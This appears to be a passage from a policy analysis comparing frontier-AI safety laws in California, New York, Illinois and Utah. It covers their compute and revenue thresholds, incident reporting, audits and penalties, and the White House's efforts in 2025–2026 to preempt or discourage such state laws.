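Only the Attorney General can sue for the civil penalty, which applies only to large frontier developers. A smaller frontier developer that publishes no transparency report breaks the law but faces no fine under the Act. Employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents can sue any frontier developer, large or small, for retaliation and recover their legal fees if they win.

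The maximum fine of $1 million is small for the companies it applies to. It is 0.2% of the revenue threshold for the upper tier. SB 1047 would have allowed a fine of about $14 million for a first violation involving a training run that cost $139 million. A company that violates its framework several times could face several penalties, but bad publicity is probably the stronger deterrent.

Outsiders will find it hard to judge how well the reporting duties work, because incident reports, whistleblower reports and the summaries on internal use are exempt from the state's public records law. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly anonymised summary of incidents, and the Attorney General must publish a similar summary of whistleblower reports.

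### How the Act ties itself to federal policy

SB 53 connects state law to federal policy in two places, one on definitions and one on incident reports.

By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the California Department of Technology must advise the Legislature on whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It must consider similar thresholds in international standards and in federal law, guidance or regulations, but it "shall align with a definition adopted in a federal law or regulation" as far as that definition is consistent with the Act's purposes.

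That qualification lets the department reject a federal definition that would defeat the Act's purpose, for example one that covered no existing model. Under the clause, the department should normally recommend a definition that Congress or an agency adopts, but it only has to consider federal guidance. A definition that appears only in an executive order would probably count as guidance, because an order is neither a statute nor an agency rule.

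Even an exact match with federal law would not change California's threshold automatically, because the department only makes recommendations and the Legislature would have to pass a bill. If the Legislature acted on the first report during 2027, the new definition would ordinarily take effect in January 2028, more than two years after Newsom signed the Act. The training compute of AI models would grow about 28-fold in that time at the rate Epoch AI has measured, 4.4-fold a year.

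The second link lets the Office of Emergency Services act without the Legislature. The office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose rules for reporting critical safety incidents are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's. The document must also be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk, but it need not require any report to California. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal rules, and the state will treat it as complying with the Act's section on incidents. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection thought this could help lead to a national standard.

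A company that chooses the federal rules and then fails to meet them violates California's Act. The clause covers guidance documents, which are often voluntary, so choosing this option could turn voluntary federal guidance into a duty that California can enforce. The option does not cover the safety framework or the transparency reports, which a developer would still have to produce in full. It also depends on the federal government having suitable rules on incidents. The 2023 order would not have qualified even if it had remained in force, because its reports covered training, security and test results, not incidents.

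The Act also does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it or that it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body. The first exception adds little, since the Constitution already makes federal law supreme. SB 53 itself preempts any rule on frontier developers' management of catastrophic risk that a California city or county has adopted since the start of 2025, so companies have one set of rules within the state.

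### Who should be able to change the threshold

Removing the Attorney General's rulemaking power went against advice that the Working Group had received in April. Arnold and Bernardo (2025) called updating "perhaps the most important element of an AI policy" in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, comments that the Institute for Law & AI published but that express only their own views. A fixed threshold can become too broad, as regulators learn that large models are manageable, or too narrow, as better methods, distillation and computing at the time of use make smaller models more capable. Arnold and Bernardo thought that both could happen at once, in which case a law might burden developers of harmless large models while missing dangerous small ones.

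They cited SB 1047 as a warning, writing that its final draft allowed no updates except for inflation. That is true of its $100 million cost test, but a state agency could have changed its compute thresholds starting in 2027.

Arnold and Bernardo discuss three reasonable concerns held by opponents of updating the threshold. Companies cannot plan if the rules change unpredictably, an agency might extend a law about catastrophes to ordinary chatbots, and state officials may lack the expertise to choose a good number. To address these concerns, they propose reviews on a fixed schedule, a clause stating the law's purpose, and a competent agency with enough staff and outside advice.

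The July version of SB 53 had adopted several of these ideas. The Attorney General would have reviewed the definition every year after consulting academics, industry and the open-source community. The Attorney General could have changed the definition, but could not have extended it to less wealthy developers, or ones well behind the frontier, without a new law. The final Act keeps the yearly review and consultation but removes the power to change the definition. The Center for Data Innovation contrasts this with the EU, where the European Commission can itself amend the AI Act's thresholds to reflect better algorithms and hardware.

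California's choice is defensible on democratic grounds, because the threshold determines who has legal duties and the Legislature answers to voters. But legislators will need to find time for a technical bill whenever the threshold goes out of date, and companies that benefit from the old one will have a strong incentive to oppose the change.

The Act's instructions may also lead the department to favor raising the threshold. It must recommend definitions that apply to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development", and as developers use more compute, a higher threshold would exclude models that have fallen behind. The September analysis gave a reason for lowering it instead, which is that the compute needed for a model capable of catastrophic harm may fall as training becomes more efficient. If both trends continue, no single compute figure will track the frontier and also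 cover every dangerous model.

The committee thought the department might also recommend capability tests. Arnold and Bernardo had suggested using compute to select the models to test. But the department must also favour definitions that developers can apply early and simply and that outsiders can verify, and developers can apply a compute threshold earlier and more simply than a capability threshold. The Center for Data Innovation would rather have Congress direct the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the successor to the AI Safety Institute, to develop a definition based on dangerous capabilities that can change over time.

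### Regulating companies instead of models

Changing the compute threshold would not satisfy people who think the law should not single out models at all. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that laws on frontier AI should cover large AI developers, not particular models or their uses. They published it in July, while SB 53 was before the Assembly. Ball co-wrote it before he joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy.

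SB 53's duties lend this idea some support. Protecting weights, listening to whistleblowers and controlling the internal use of AI are company practices, and it would make little sense for them to depend on one model's operation count. A model threshold also misses a developer that spreads its compute across several models. A company that trains three models with 6 × 10^25 operations each has used 1.8 × 10^26 in total, yet it has no frontier model under the Act.

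Changes in how developers improve their models strengthen the case for regulating leading companies rather than training runs above a certain size. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that scaling up pre-training made regulation easier. It required huge amounts of computing power and energy, so governments could see which companies were doing it and roughly predict what the models would be able to do. If more of the improvement comes from other methods, regulators will learn less from the size of a training run, while a list of the leading companies may stay useful for longer.

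A few weeks before Ball and Ramakrishnan published, the California Working Group had cautioned against general tests of company size. Small organisations can build influential and risky models, as the group illustrated with the Chinese company DeepSeek. Even Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI may look small by some ordinary measures, such as head count. A size test could also cover a huge company from another industry that is only experimenting with AI. Arnold and Bernardo likewise preferred compute, combined with other measures, because the special risks come from the models and the companies that build them vary so much.

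These objections are strong against head count or total revenue, but weaker against a measure specific to AI, such as a company's yearly spending on developing models. A retailer that experiments with chatbots would fall below such a threshold, and a small but well-funded AI laboratory would exceed it. The threshold would still miss a capable model from a company that spends little, but a compute threshold would usually miss that model too.

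SB 53 regulates partly by company and partly by model. Its revenue test avoids one problem the Working Group identified, because a large company from another industry is covered only if it has trained, or started to train, a frontier model. Under the July text, a developer that had trained one model above 10^26 operations had duties for all its foundation models, and had to explain why it excluded any of them from its safety protocol. The September amendments limited the framework and the transparency reports to frontier models, so under the final Act a leading company can release a very capable model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations without reporting on it. The whistleblower provisions kept the broader scope, so the company may not retaliate against an employee responsible for safety who warns the Attorney General about a catastrophic risk from that model.

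## New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315

New York's legislature passed a frontier-model bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025, three months before California's legislature passed SB 53. The New York bill was much stricter than SB 53, and Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it only if the legislature replaced most of it with California's text. The legislature did so in early 2026. A few months later, Illinois used the same text for SB 315 and added a requirement for yearly independent audits. Both laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

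### The bill New York passed in June 2025

State senator Andrew Gounardes introduced the RAISE Act in March 2025, two months after President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110. The Senate approved it on 12 June by a near-unanimous vote, as IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk* reported. Because the federal order was gone and SB 53 was unfinished, the closest precedent was California's vetoed SB 1047. Much of the New York bill reads like a shorter version of SB 1047.

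The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) defined a frontier model as any AI model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million. SB 1047 had used the same two tests. Both bills valued computing at market prices for cloud services, but New York counted only the final training run, while SB 1047 did not specify which runs counted. The difference could matter because Clark's estimate for a run of 10^26 operations exceeds $100 million only with his allowance for bugs and failed runs, so New York's bill would not have covered such a model.

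The bill's duties applied to a "large developer", a company that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing for such models. Before deploying a frontier model, the company had to write a safety and security protocol, publish it with redactions, put appropriate safeguards in place, and record its tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. Deployment included the company's own use of the model, except for training, evaluation or legal compliance.

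The strictest provision barred a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or from conduct by the model that would be a serious crime if a person did it. The developer would have judged the risk itself, without needing the state's approval. But the Attorney General could have asked a court to stop a deployment and sought penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for each later one.

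SB 1047 would still have placed heavier requirements on developers, since it regulated training as well as release. New York's bill did not require developers to hire auditors, to be able to shut a model down, or to check the customers of computing clusters. The bill as introduced protected whistleblowers and required third-party evaluations, according to CSIS, but legislators removed both provisions before passing it.

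### The rule for distilled models

Under the bill's most original provision, a model distilled from one that passed both main tests also counted as a frontier model if its own compute cost exceeded $5 million. An earlier print from the New York State Senate set no minimum cost, so such a model would have qualified however little its developer spent on compute.

The $5 million condition excluded small projects but still reached far below the main threshold. At $2 per chip-hour and the speed Meta achieved with Llama, $5 million buys 2.5 million chip-hours:

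2.5 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 4 × 10^14 operations per second = 3.6 × 10^24 operations

That is about one twenty-eighth of 10^26, and well under the European Union's threshold of 10^25.

CSIS thinks legislators probably added the rule because of DeepSeek's R1, which it describes as a distilled model with a reported cost of $6 million. But the rule would probably not have applied to a company like DeepSeek, because only large developers had duties and a company that had spent $6 million on one distilled model was far below the $100 million total. The rule would have mattered more for a company that already had a frontier model and wanted to release a smaller, cheaper version of it.

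The bill also defined distillation narrowly. The original model had to meet the 10^26 and $100 million thresholds itself, so a model distilled from another distilled model did not count. The method had to be supervised learning, in which a model learns to reproduce given answers, and the new model had to be smaller than the original and about as capable. A developer who used a stronger model to grade a new model's attempts during reinforcement learning could have argued that the rule did not apply.

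New York's final law has no rule on distillation, so it has no provision aimed at capable models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. CSIS suggests that legislators recognised that other techniques might also produce small but powerful models, and that the rule would have missed those models. A simpler explanation is that they replaced all the definitions with California's, which did not mention distillation.

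### The rewrite, December 2025 to March 2026

Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025, close to her deadline. She wrote in a memorandum that it "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The complaint is fair for the ban on deploying models that posed unreasonable risks, because the bill never explained which risks those were. It is less convincing for the bill's scope, which was defined by specific amounts of computing and money.

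Her approval came with a condition, which Davis Polk's *New York Joins California* describes: the legislature had to pass agreed changes, known as chapter amendments, that brought the Act closer to SB 53. Gounardes introduced them on 8 January 2026 and Hochul signed them on 27 March. The amending bill, from the New York State Senate (2026), repealed the June text and put a new one in its place. (The June text was due to take effect 90 days after it became law, which would have been 19 March. Read literally, it was in force for eight days.)

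| | Bill passed in June 2025 | Law as amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | Any AI model above 10^26 operations and $100 million | Foundation model above 10^26 operations |
| Distilled models | Included above $5 million | No special rule |
| Who has the main duties | Developers that have spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million |
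| Deployment at unreasonable risk | Prohibited | No prohibition |
| Harm that counts as catastrophic | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |
| Who receives the reports | Attorney General and the state's homeland security division | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
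| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

New York took its new definitions of a foundation model, a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer from California. It also adopted California's rule that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the 10^26 operations, a point the June bill had not addressed.

These changes both widened and narrowed the law. Without the cost test, a company that trains a model with just over 10^26 operations for $70 million is a frontier developer and must publish a basic transparency report. But the switch from a spending test to a revenue test exempts some well-funded start-ups from the main duties. Under the June bill, a company with low revenue that spent $150 million on a single training run would have needed a full safety protocol before deploying the model, but the amended law doesn't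 require it to have a safety framework.

New York kept its shorter, 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, but fewer incidents now qualify. Under the June bill, a developer would have had to report the theft of a model's weights if the theft showed an increased risk of critical harm. The amended law uses California's list, under which a theft counts only if it results in death or injury, so a developer doesn't have to report a theft that has caused neither.

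#### The new office and the register

New York's law differs from California's mainly in how the state administers it. The new office is part of the department that supervises the state's banks and insurers, and it can write rules to implement the Act. It may also consider additional reporting requirements, such as asking developers for information after an incident or requiring them to submit their safety frameworks. SB 53 gives no California agency a comparable general power. The New York office cannot change the 10^26 figure, which is in the statute, but it could probably settle two questions that SB 53 leaves open: what counts as an operation, and how to count another company's training run.

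From 1 January 2027, large frontier developers must also have a current disclosure statement on file to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. The statement gives the company's addresses and contacts, and lists everyone who owns at least 5% of it, or at least 50% if its shares trade publicly. Companies must renew the statement every two years and pay a share of the office's costs. The penalty for filing late is $1,000 a day, which is trivial for a company with $500 million in revenue, but the office will also publish a list of the companies that have filed.

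The Act exempts Empire AI, a publicly supported research consortium, and accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic research. It gives private citizens no right to sue. It also has no whistleblower protections, which CSIS calls a missed opportunity because they cost little and can give early warning of danger.

### Illinois's SB 315

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act began as a bill in January 2025, but the Senate took no action on it for about a year. Senator Mary Edly-Allen, a Democrat, revived it in May 2026 with four amendments. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, the Senate passed it 52 to 5 on 21 May, and the House passed it unchanged, 110 to 0, on 27 May. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July.

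The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a frontier model and a large frontier developer as California does, with thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in yearly revenue. It gives catastrophic risk and critical safety incidents the same meaning as New York's law.

Illinois defines a frontier developer slightly differently from California and New York, and the difference could matter. California and New York cover someone who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold. Illinois omits that phrase and covers anyone who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications" in the definition. Under California's wording, a company that further trains another developer's published model, bringing the combined total past 10^26 operations, can argue that it never used that many itself.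 That argument is weaker in Illinois, where a court could more easily consider the combined total. Nothing suggests that the legislature intended the difference.

Illinois also encourages but does not require frontier developers to report critical safety incidents involving foundation models below the threshold, a modest acknowledgement that such models can be dangerous.

#### The annual audit

SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify as large frontier developers, whichever is later. Illinois was the first state to enact such a requirement, though California's legislature had considered audits in SB 1047 and SB 53, and New York's had considered outside evaluations. An earlier Illinois House bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, also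 included a requirement for third-party audits of large frontier developers. Representative Daniel Didech, who wrote that bill, later became SB 315's lead sponsor in the House.

Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor must have access to all the materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted documents, although the developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. The auditor's report must describe:

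- whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act's requirements on safety frameworks and transparency;
- any material deviations from those requirements, the reasons for them and recommended improvements;
- the developer's internal controls, including whether the responsible senior staff have real authority;
- the methods, the people involved and any conflicts of interest.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish it with redactions, along with a summary.

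Under the Act, the auditor examines the developer's compliance and does not have to test any model. Some commentaries nevertheless describe these as audits of AI models. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), for example, refers to "independent third-party safety audits of frontier AI models". Because the audit covers compliance, a company that writes a weak safety framework and follows it could get a good report. The audit is more useful for catching a company that publishes an impressive framework and ignores it, which outsiders would otherwise be unlikely to discover.

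Illinois requires auditors to have demonstrated competence and experience and to include people who know frontier-model safety, but it does not license them, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out. Virginia has ordered a study of a licensing system. Illinois officials will have limited means of checking an auditor's work, because the Act entitles the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General only to a redacted copy of the report.

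#### Supporters and opponents

SB 315 had sponsors from both parties, and the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) explains it without criticism. OpenAI endorsed it as one of the strongest frontier-safety laws, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Two years earlier, OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 and argued that the federal government should set the rules. Its support for SB 315 is easier to reconcile with that position because the bill does not restrict the release of models, and by 2026 OpenAI already faced nearly the same duties in two other states.

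Most of the negotiation was about the audits. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that amendments addressed concerns from Senate Republicans, Anthropic, the advocacy group Secure AI and the state's emergency management agency. The changes clarified who may act as an auditor, what the audit must include and how companies can protect proprietary information. Legislators also delayed requirements from 2027 to 2028 and ruled out private lawsuits. Only five legislators, all senators, voted against the bill on the floor.

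### Why states copied California

After January 2025, state legislators had no lasting federal definition to borrow, but from September 2025 California had an enacted law that many of the leading developers already had to follow.

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a bill with its own tests, a rule on distillation and a bar on deployment. By December, Governor Hochul wanted California's version. In a statement quoted in GRC Report's *New York Moves to Rein In Frontier AI*, she said that the law built on California's framework, "creating a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states". The amendments copied California's definitions, and New York's legislative findings also follow California's almost sentence by sentence, including the mention of wildfire forecasting and prevention among the benefits of AI.

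Illinois then took its definitions from California and its disclosure statements from New York. It also copied a drafting slip from New York's section on late filings, which refers to anyone who operates a "large frontier model". Neither state's Act defines that term. New York's drafters presumably meant a frontier model belonging to a large frontier developer.

CSIS adds that state legislators coordinated their work and that many of the same companies, researchers and advocacy groups commented on the bills. Companies had a practical reason to accept a copy of SB 53, since most of it required documents they were already producing for California. A bill that defined frontier models differently would have created more legal work and uncertainty about which models it covered.

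The 10^26 figure therefore still has a federal origin, but states now take it from California. New York and Illinois also loosened its connection to federal policy by leaving out SB 53's instruction to recommend definitions that match federal law. New York's office must still report every year from 2028 on whether the Act needs updating, and Illinois's agency must do so from 2029.

A Massachusetts bill uses the same compute and revenue tests, but Michigan's HB 4668 has no compute threshold. According to CSIS, it would apply to models that cost more than $5 million to develop, if the developer's models cost over $100 million in total during the previous 12 months. Neither state had enacted its bill by June 2026, and a Utah bill had failed after the White House opposed it.

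### Whether one framework can satisfy all three states

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework required from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Usual deadline for incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Incident reports go to | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
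| Disclosure statement | None | Renewed every two years | Renewed every year |
| Whistleblower protections | Yes | None | Yes |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

(CSIS gives Illinois's usual deadline as 15 days, but the text of the bill and the Senate Republicans' summary both give 72 hours.)

A large developer can almost certainly use one safety framework in California, New York and Illinois. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* concludes that California and New York require identical frameworks and transparency reports, and Illinois lists the same ten subjects for the framework. The wording differs slightly. New York requires the company to describe "in detail" how it handles each subject, while Illinois and California require it to describe how it approaches each one. Illinois also requires the risk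 summaries in the transparency report to be in a machine-readable format. A company that writes to New York's level of detail and uses Illinois's format should satisfy all three laws.

The company can simplify incident reporting by using a 72-hour deadline in all three states. It must still send each report to the right bodies in each state, and send all three states summaries of the risks from its internal use of models, normally every three months. It must also register and pay fees in New York and Illinois, and arrange the Illinois audit. These tasks take staff time but do not require the company to build or test its models differently for each state.

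Lawyers disagree about what to call the result. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a common regulatory model, and Crowell & Moring write that the three states have in effect created a national compliance standard. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an "emerging patchwork" of state laws. Crowell & Moring's description fits the threshold and the framework, which make up most of the substance, while "patchwork" better describes the registers, fees and deadlines.

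All three states can penalise a large developer for failing to follow its own framework. If a company uses one framework for all three, a single breach could therefore lead to three lawsuits and, for a first violation, penalties of up to $3 million in total. The Illinois audit makes this more likely. If the auditor finds that a company skipped a test promised in its framework, the published report could give the attorneys general of California and New York the evidence they need, even though those states chose not to require audits.

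California, New York and Illinois may all accept compliance with federal rules in place of some state duties. New York's provision, like California's, covers only incident reporting, and developers who use it must send the state copies of their federal reports. Illinois's provision covers its whole Act, but the federal rules must require independent audits at least substantially equivalent to Illinois's, so the voluntary model testing that the White House set up in June 2026 would not qualify. Congress could also displace all three laws, as bills before it in 2026 proposed.

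The three definitions match only because legislators copied them, and each state can change its own. If California raised its threshold to 2 × 10^26 operations in 2028, a new model trained with 1.5 × 10^26 operations would not be a frontier model there, but it would be one in New York and Illinois until their legislatures raised their thresholds too.

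## Utah's HB 286 and the White House campaign against state AI laws

California, New York and Illinois have Democratic governors and legislatures. HB 286 was an attempt to pass a law much like theirs in Utah, a Republican state. Representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican who once worked for Google, introduced it in January 2026, a month after President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. In February the White House called the bill "unfixable", and the Utah House never voted on it. Congress had set no federal standard for frontier models, so the administration had no statute to override state laws and relied on persuasion, the threat of lawsuits and conditions on federal money.

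### A California-style bill with a plan for children

The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), the version of HB 286 that went to the House floor, took most of its definitions from California's SB 53. It would have required large frontier developers to publish and follow a public safety plan on the same ten subjects as California's safety framework, and to publish summaries of their risk assessments before deploying a new frontier model. Like SB 53, the bill did not let the state block a release.

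| | California's SB 53 | Utah's HB 286 |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | More than 10^26 operations | At least 10^26 operations |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue of at least $500 million |
| Child protection plan | None | Large frontier developers with a widely used chatbot |
| Who must report incidents | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers |
| Theft of a model's weights | Reportable if it results in death or injury | Always reportable |
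| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

HB 286 would have been less strict than California's law for frontier developers with less revenue. It would have barred them from misleading the public about their risks or punishing whistleblowers, but would not have required them to file reports. It would have been stricter than California's law for large developers, which would have had to report any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights. Employees who suffered retaliation could have sued for reinstatement and double back pay.

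The child protection plan was Utah's main addition. It applied to a large frontier developer whose chatbot had at least a million monthly users and was likely to attract minors. The company would have had to explain how it assessed and reduced the risk of the chatbot causing a minor's death, injury or severe emotional distress through behavior that would be intentional or reckless if a person did it.

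This duty covered any foundation model in the chatbot, however little compute its training had used, so the 10^26 threshold determined only which companies had to comply. A company that had trained one frontier model would have needed a plan even for a chatbot running on a much smaller model, but a company that had never trained one would have needed no plan, even with 50 million users. According to KUER's *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill* (2026), Fiefia was inspired by Adam Raine, a 16-year-old whose family says ChatGPT encouraged his suicide. The threshold fit that harm poorly, because a chatbot trained with fewer than 10^26 operations could also encourage suicide. Fiefia's second bill, HB 438, dealt with companion chatbots directly.

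### How the bill died

A House committee voted 8 to 0 for the bill on 27 January, with two members not voting (Utah House of Representatives, 2026). The bill reached the House floor on 5 February, where the Republican majority leader, Casey Snider, moved to "circle" it, or put it on hold. On 12 February, the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs sent its one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (White House, 2026). The memo says the administration is "categorically opposed" to the bill and describes the bill as unfixable and contrary to the president's AI agenda. It gives no legal reason and suggests no amendment.

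The House sent HB 286 back to its Rules Committee on 3 March. On 6 March, the last day of the session, it filed the bill with those that had not passed, according to BillTrack50 (2026). PYMNTS's *Failed Utah AI Bill Highlights Ongoing Conflict Between States and Feds* (2026) and Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) report that the bill died in the state Senate, but it never reached that chamber. The error may come from confusion with HB 438, which passed the House 68 to 1 and fell three votes short in the Senate, as KSL's *Utah built a shield against AI harm* reports.

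It is unclear whether the White House killed the bill. UPR's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026) places the memo a few days before Snider's motion, but the dated log in FastDemocracy's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026) puts the motion first. Deseret News (2026) reported that House leaders cancelled the floor vote because of unresolved questions. However, the pressure had started before the memo. A source told Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which broke the story on 15 February, that White House officials had spent the previous two weeks urging Fiefia to drop the bill. According to the source, one official had said he would not be satisfied whatever Fiefia did. Those conversations began at about the time of the cancelled vote and may have contributed to the cancellation.

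The memo probably did more to keep the bill from being revived. House Speaker Mike Schultz said afterwards that he understood the administration's concerns and would go ahead with HB 438 instead. Melissa McKay of the Child First Policy Center, a Utah advocacy group, said in Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026) that the memo had caused enough confusion to doom HB 286.

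The bill had critics in Utah too. Kirk Cullimore, the Senate majority leader, told Deseret News that a state can better protect children by regulating the products they use than by regulating the underlying technology. Caden Rosenbaum of the Libertas Institute, a libertarian-leaning group, said the bill went beyond the California and New York laws and would be very difficult to comply with. It did go further, for example on children and stolen weights. But California had required safety frameworks from the same companies since January, so they could have reused most of that work in Utah.

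Fiefia answered that his bill did not interfere with AI development. *As White House blocks Utah AI bill, other chatbot and deepfake regulations* (Cabrera, 2026) reports that he described it as asking companies to explain how they will keep children and the public safe, and to report incidents. That description is fair, since the bill let each company choose its own safeguards, although the state could have fined a company for ignoring them. Republican leaders also mentioned national security. When KUER asked Senator Mike McKell, the bill's Senate sponsor, about the White House's national security concerns, he did not explain them.

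Fiefia said in Bloomberg Government's *AI Bills Stall in GOP States Despite Lingering Safety Concerns* (2026) that he expected the debate to continue in 2027, perhaps with a stronger bill. In June he beat a sitting state senator in the Republican primary with 69.5% of the vote, and in November he won the seat. At the end of that month it was still unclear whether he would introduce another frontier-model bill.

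The White House also intervened in Nebraska and Tennessee, where Republicans had introduced bills modelled on the California and New York laws. An April article, also titled *Scoop* (Axios, 2026), reports that officials called lawmakers in both states and that the sponsors then narrowed their bills to cover only chatbots. Ken Yager, the Tennessee sponsor, told a committee that his bill no longer regulated a company "simply because they are a frontier developer". Fifty Republican state lawmakers had written to Trump in March to object to the pressure on Utah and other states.

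Republican legislators had a reason not to oppose a Republican president. The White House had much less influence over Democrats, and Democratic-led Illinois passed SB 315 less than three months after HB 286 failed.

### Federal policy and its legal force

On 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). As a federal statute, the moratorium would probably have blocked both New York's RAISE Act, which the legislature had passed three weeks before the vote, and SB 53, which was still in the California Assembly. The vote is only weak evidence that senators oppose preemption in general, because the moratorium would not have replaced the state laws with federal safety rules.

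Trump then turned to executive action. He signed Executive Order 14365, which appears in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), on 11 December 2025. It calls for a "minimally burdensome" national framework and gives federal agencies five tasks in the meantime:

- The Justice Department must set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court, for example for interfering with interstate commerce.
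- The Commerce Department must publish a list of "onerous" state laws within 90 days, by 11 March 2026.
- Commerce must deny states on that list certain money from a federal broadband programme, and other agencies must consider making grants conditional on a state not enacting or not enforcing such laws.
- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) must consider a federal disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws.
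- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) must explain when its ban on deceptive business practices preempts state laws that make AI models alter truthful outputs.

The order binds these agencies but does not displace any state law, as JD Supra's *Navigating the Emerging Federal-State AI Showdown* points out. SB 53 therefore took effect on schedule, three weeks after Trump signed the order. The funding conditions apply only as far as federal law allows, but they could still have an effect without a court ruling, because a state that wanted the money might agree not to enforce its law.

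Two parts of the order could readily be used against frontier-model laws. Commerce's list must include laws that may compel developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment, and SB 53 and the laws copied from it mostly require disclosure. An FCC disclosure standard would also overlap with those requirements, but the FCC could preempt state laws only if Congress had given it authority over AI models, and its main statute concerns communications.

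Both depended on Commerce. The FCC's deadline runs from the day Commerce publishes its list, and it is unclear whether Commerce has done so. PYMNTS wrote on 20 April that Commerce had delivered a report singling out laws in California, Colorado and New York. Four days later, Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) mentioned only that the list had been due on 11 March.

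The order's exemption for child safety applies only to the legislation the White House was to recommend to Congress, although some accounts describe it as broader. The task force could still challenge a state's child safety law, and nothing in the order stopped the White House from opposing HB 286. A federal statute that followed the exemption might have spared the bill's child protection plan, but not its safety plan for catastrophic risks.

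The White House published that recommendation, a legislative framework, on 20 March 2026. It asked Congress to preempt state laws in favour of a national standard, but the recommendation itself left SB 53 and the RAISE Act unchanged. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, called the framework "light on protection". Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, welcomed the framework's urgency but warned that an overly restrictive approach might invite legal challenge.

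On 1 July, more than three months after its deadline, the FTC voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement. Under the statement, federal law would impliedly preempt a law like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) still described the statement as proposed in late November. Even a final statement would only give the agency's view of existing law, which a court could reject. The preemption theory also applies poorly to frontier-model laws, because none of the three states' laws requires a developer to change a model's truthful answers.

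### The Colorado suits

The Justice Department does not appear to have sued over SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315 by late November 2026. SB 53 had been in force for almost eleven months by then. The New York and Illinois laws had not yet taken effect, but that would not have prevented a suit, since the department challenged Colorado's law before its effective date.

Colorado's law was the only one Trump named in the order. It required developers and users of AI to prevent discrimination in areas such as mortgage lending, university admissions and hiring, and did not regulate models by training compute. Elon Musk's company xAI sued on 9 April 2026 to block the law before it took effect on 30 June, and the Justice Department (2026) moved to join the case on 24 April. The law firm Proskauer (2026) thought the department's move was the federal government's first attempt to invalidate a state AI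 law since the order.

No court ruled on the challenge. On 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement law based mainly on notices to consumers. EPIC said the new law had lost many important safety and testing requirements. The administration could count that as a success, because the state weakened its law while the suits were pending, but it did not get a precedent to use against California.

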